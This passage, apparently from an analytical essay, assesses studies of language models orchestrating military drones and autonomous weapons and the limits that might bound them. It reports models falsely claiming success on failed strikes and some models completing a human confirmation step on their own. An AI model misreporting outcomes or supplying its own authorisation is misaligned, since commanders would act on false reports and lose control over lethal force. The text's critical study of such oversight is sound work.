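Of the study's 1,037 scored trials, 123 failed, and the model reported success in 62 of those. In 30 of the 62, the model was repeating a false success message from the server. At this rate, an army that relied on the model's strike reports would mistake about half of its failed strikes for successes, and replacing the model would fix only some of these errors.

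None of these missions involved recognising a target. The models received data on the drone's position, speed and condition, but no detailed information about its surroundings. The 27 scored flights on real aircraft took place in a netted cage, with a safety pilot ready to take over. The study is strong evidence that simple software can keep a drone inside a boundary, but it offers no evidence about what a model would attack within that boundary.

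### Written rules of engagement at a simulated checkpoint

Some rules are hard to turn into a calculation. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (April 2026), Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues tried giving such rules to the model in words. In their simulation, drones, ground vehicles and robots guard a checkpoint with four gates under thirty written rules. For example, the system must keep at least one machine at each gate and must not use lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent.

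For each command, software picks the three rules whose wording matches it best and adds them to the model's prompt. The model returns a plan in a fixed format, and a "judge" checks the plan against the rules. The researchers tested four open models, with between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, on ten commands, using an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

The smallest model, Gemma-2B, succeeded on all ten commands and took about four seconds on average to respond. LLaMA-3.1 succeeded on eight under the looser of two scoring methods and seven under the stricter, and Qwen-2.5 did worst. One command was to send everything to the east gate at once, which breaks the rule that every gate must be covered. Some models sent several machines there and left other gates empty.

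Gemma's perfect score is weak evidence, because ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The judge is also not fully independent. It is the same model with a different prompt, so it may share the first model's misunderstandings, and the looser score is the judge's own verdict.

Another gap is that the software chooses only three rules and may leave out one that matters. In the paper's example of an unknown vehicle at the west gate, it selects the rules on inspection, identification and restricted zones, but not the rule on lethal force. None of the ten commands asked the system to fire, so the experiment did not show whether the omission would matter.

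Several of the rules also assume that the system has correctly identified what it is observing. One limits it to observation if noncombatants are suspected to be present, but an ambulance that the model has labelled as a launcher would not trigger that rule. Ordinary software could enforce the rule about gates by counting the machines, but to enforce the rule about noncombatants it would first have to recognise them reliably.

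### Fresh authorisation after a set number of steps

An army could require a person to renew the model's authority every 20 steps, for example. Accuracy per step would stay the same, but no error could affect more than 20 steps before someone had a chance to notice it. A strike within those 20 steps still could not be undone, so a person should also have to approve each weapon release.

The model must not be able to supply the authorisation itself. In the drone study, some models completed a confirmation step on their own. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a second step on a channel the model cannot write to. Designers must also decide what happens if nobody answers. Stopping is the safe choice, but it lets an enemy end the mission by jamming the link.

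ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. It cites research, including a study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation. Five seconds may be enough to see passenger windows on a supposed launcher, but it is far too short to find out that a building has become a school.

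### Keeping the task record outside the model

The fourth limit deals with lost orders and false claims of progress. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits a long computer task among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of the task and sets one small job at a time. An executor does each job in a fresh context, without the history of earlier attempts. An auditor then checks the result but cannot change it. The manager marks an item as complete only if the auditor found evidence for it.

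The researchers, who work at Alibaba, mostly used the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, for all three roles.

| Test | Success without the separate record | Success with it | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (mixed computer work) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (typed commands) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (long desktop tasks) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many |

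In one task, the ordinary agent clicked on the same unresponsive window for more than 400 steps. The new arrangement recorded the failure, and the next executor worked on the missing evidence. Claude Opus 4.7's score on 34 of the desktop tasks also rose, from about 20% to 35%. The OSWorld comparison is less direct than the others because its baseline came from the test's published results and used a different way of controlling the computer.

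This is good evidence that an external record reduces failures caused by long contexts. It should help a drone orchestrator retain an order not to strike the clinic road, if someone enters the order correctly. But even in the best of these results, one task in five remained incomplete. Ma and colleagues also found smaller gains, and sometimes losses, where a task depended mainly on a single ability. They point out that an auditor cannot supply a capability the model lacks, such as visual perception.

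The auditor could open the finished file and read it. An auditor checking whether a drone has correctly identified a vehicle as a launcher would instead have to look at images, perhaps with the same model that made the first identification. The harness also audits each job after the executor has finished, which is too late for a strike. An army would need to make identification a separate job and audit it before the model could request a weapon.

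### Whether a tightly bounded model is still useful

Limits reduce the flexibility that makes language models attractive, and an army that knows in advance what it wants a drone to do is better off with a fixed script. Ramos Silva and Burke also flew their standard missions with a script instead of a language model, and the script completed all eight missions that it could run. On the six ordinary missions, the models' success rates ranged from 76% to 100% with one autopilot and from 60% to 100% with the other.

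The models were useful for tasks that nobody had scripted. Told to find the nearest hospital and fly there, they looked it up on a map service and completed the trip in 37 of 51 trials. The researchers had widened the geofence for this mission from one kilometre to 15. Models from five companies also completed an improvised task on each of two real aircraft, although some needed several attempts. The models could still interpret an unfamiliar order within a geofence, but the geofence had to be wide enough to include the destination.

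This suggests dividing the work between a language model and fixed software. The model could decide which drone searches which valley, replace a drone whose battery is low and rewrite the plan when the weather changes. The software would control the weapons and allow a strike only in a given area, before a given time and on a type of target that a narrow recogniser had confirmed. The army would keep most of its flexibility in planning but lose most of it in choosing targets.

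The division is less clear in practice, because the planner decides where the armed drones go and what their cameras see. But dividing the work would make testing easier. If a separate safeguard stopped nine out of ten of the wrong strikes that the planner would otherwise cause, the planner would need a failure rate of one in 1,000 for the overall rate to be one in 10,000. Showing that the planner fails no more than once in 1,000 missions takes about 3,000 missions without a failure, instead of 30,000 for the stricter rate. Testers would have to measure the safeguard on the mistakes the planner actually makes, because a geofence, for example, might stop every strike in the wrong place but none on the wrong vehicle.

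Tight limits on where and how long a weapon can operate work best where a mistake would harm few civilians, such as over open sea. In a city, a weapon confined to a small area for a short time can still hit a school bus. Commanders are likely to want a language model's flexibility most in crowded, changing places, where these limits protect people least.

### Perfection, a soldier or the older weapon

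Even a good test result does not determine what failure rate is acceptable. Some critics of autonomous weapons accept no machine error that kills a civilian. Testing can never show that a weapon meets that standard, because even when a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is above zero. The standard therefore amounts to a permanent ban, and its supporters would do better to defend it on moral grounds than to ask for more data.

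Showing that a model is no worse than trained soldiers would take far fewer test missions. If soldiers made a wrong strike in one mission out of 100, 300 missions without a wrong strike would be enough, a hundredth of the number needed to show a rate of one in 10,000. But someone would first have to measure the soldiers' rate on the same missions, which none of the three engineering studies did.

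The comparison also depends on which people the software is tested against, because a tired platoon under fire is easier to outperform than a rested analyst with several images. If a soldier using the software made fewer mistakes than either alone, the software's advantage over an unaided soldier would be a poor reason to remove the person. The law of war requires feasible precautions, and keeping that soldier involved would often be feasible.

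Horowitz would compare a new weapon with the one it replaces. This is practical because armies already have records of how existing weapons perform, but some of those weapons have performed badly. ARI recounts how American Patriot missile batteries twice hit friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. After the first incident, the Army put launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. An officer then ordered the launchers to ready status in preparation, and the system fired automatically.

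Engineers could trace what the Patriot had done because it followed fixed rules. A language model with the same error rate might be harder to correct, since nobody can point to the line of code that caused the mistake. If so, the army would be worse off after each failure than it was with the Patriot.

Comparing error rates per strike can also hide a rise in total harm. If a model makes half as many wrong strikes per attack but is cheap enough that the army attacks ten times as often, the number of wrong strikes rises fivefold. An orchestrator also takes over work from planners, pilots and analysts rather than replacing a single weapon, and an army may use it in streets where the army would never have fired a radar-seeking missile. The older weapon is a fair standard only if the new system would do the same job in the same places.
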